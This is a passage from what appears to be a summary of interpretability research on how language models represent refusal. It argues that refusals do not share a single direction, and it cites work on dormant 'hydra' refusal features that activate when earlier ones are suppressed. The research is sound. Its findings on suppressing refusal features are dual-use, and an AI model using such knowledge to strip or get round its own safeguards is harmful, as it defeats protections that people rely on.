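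This study refutes the idea that a model represents every kind of refusal by the same direction. Arditi's group had not claimed this, though their title could suggest it, and their result on harmful requests still stands. The study's conclusions apply to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers caution that models with 70 billion or more may have richer or more redundant mechanisms that behave differently. They also cite Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier refusal features. If such backups are common, a search of unaltered models alone will miss some directions that can produce a refusal.
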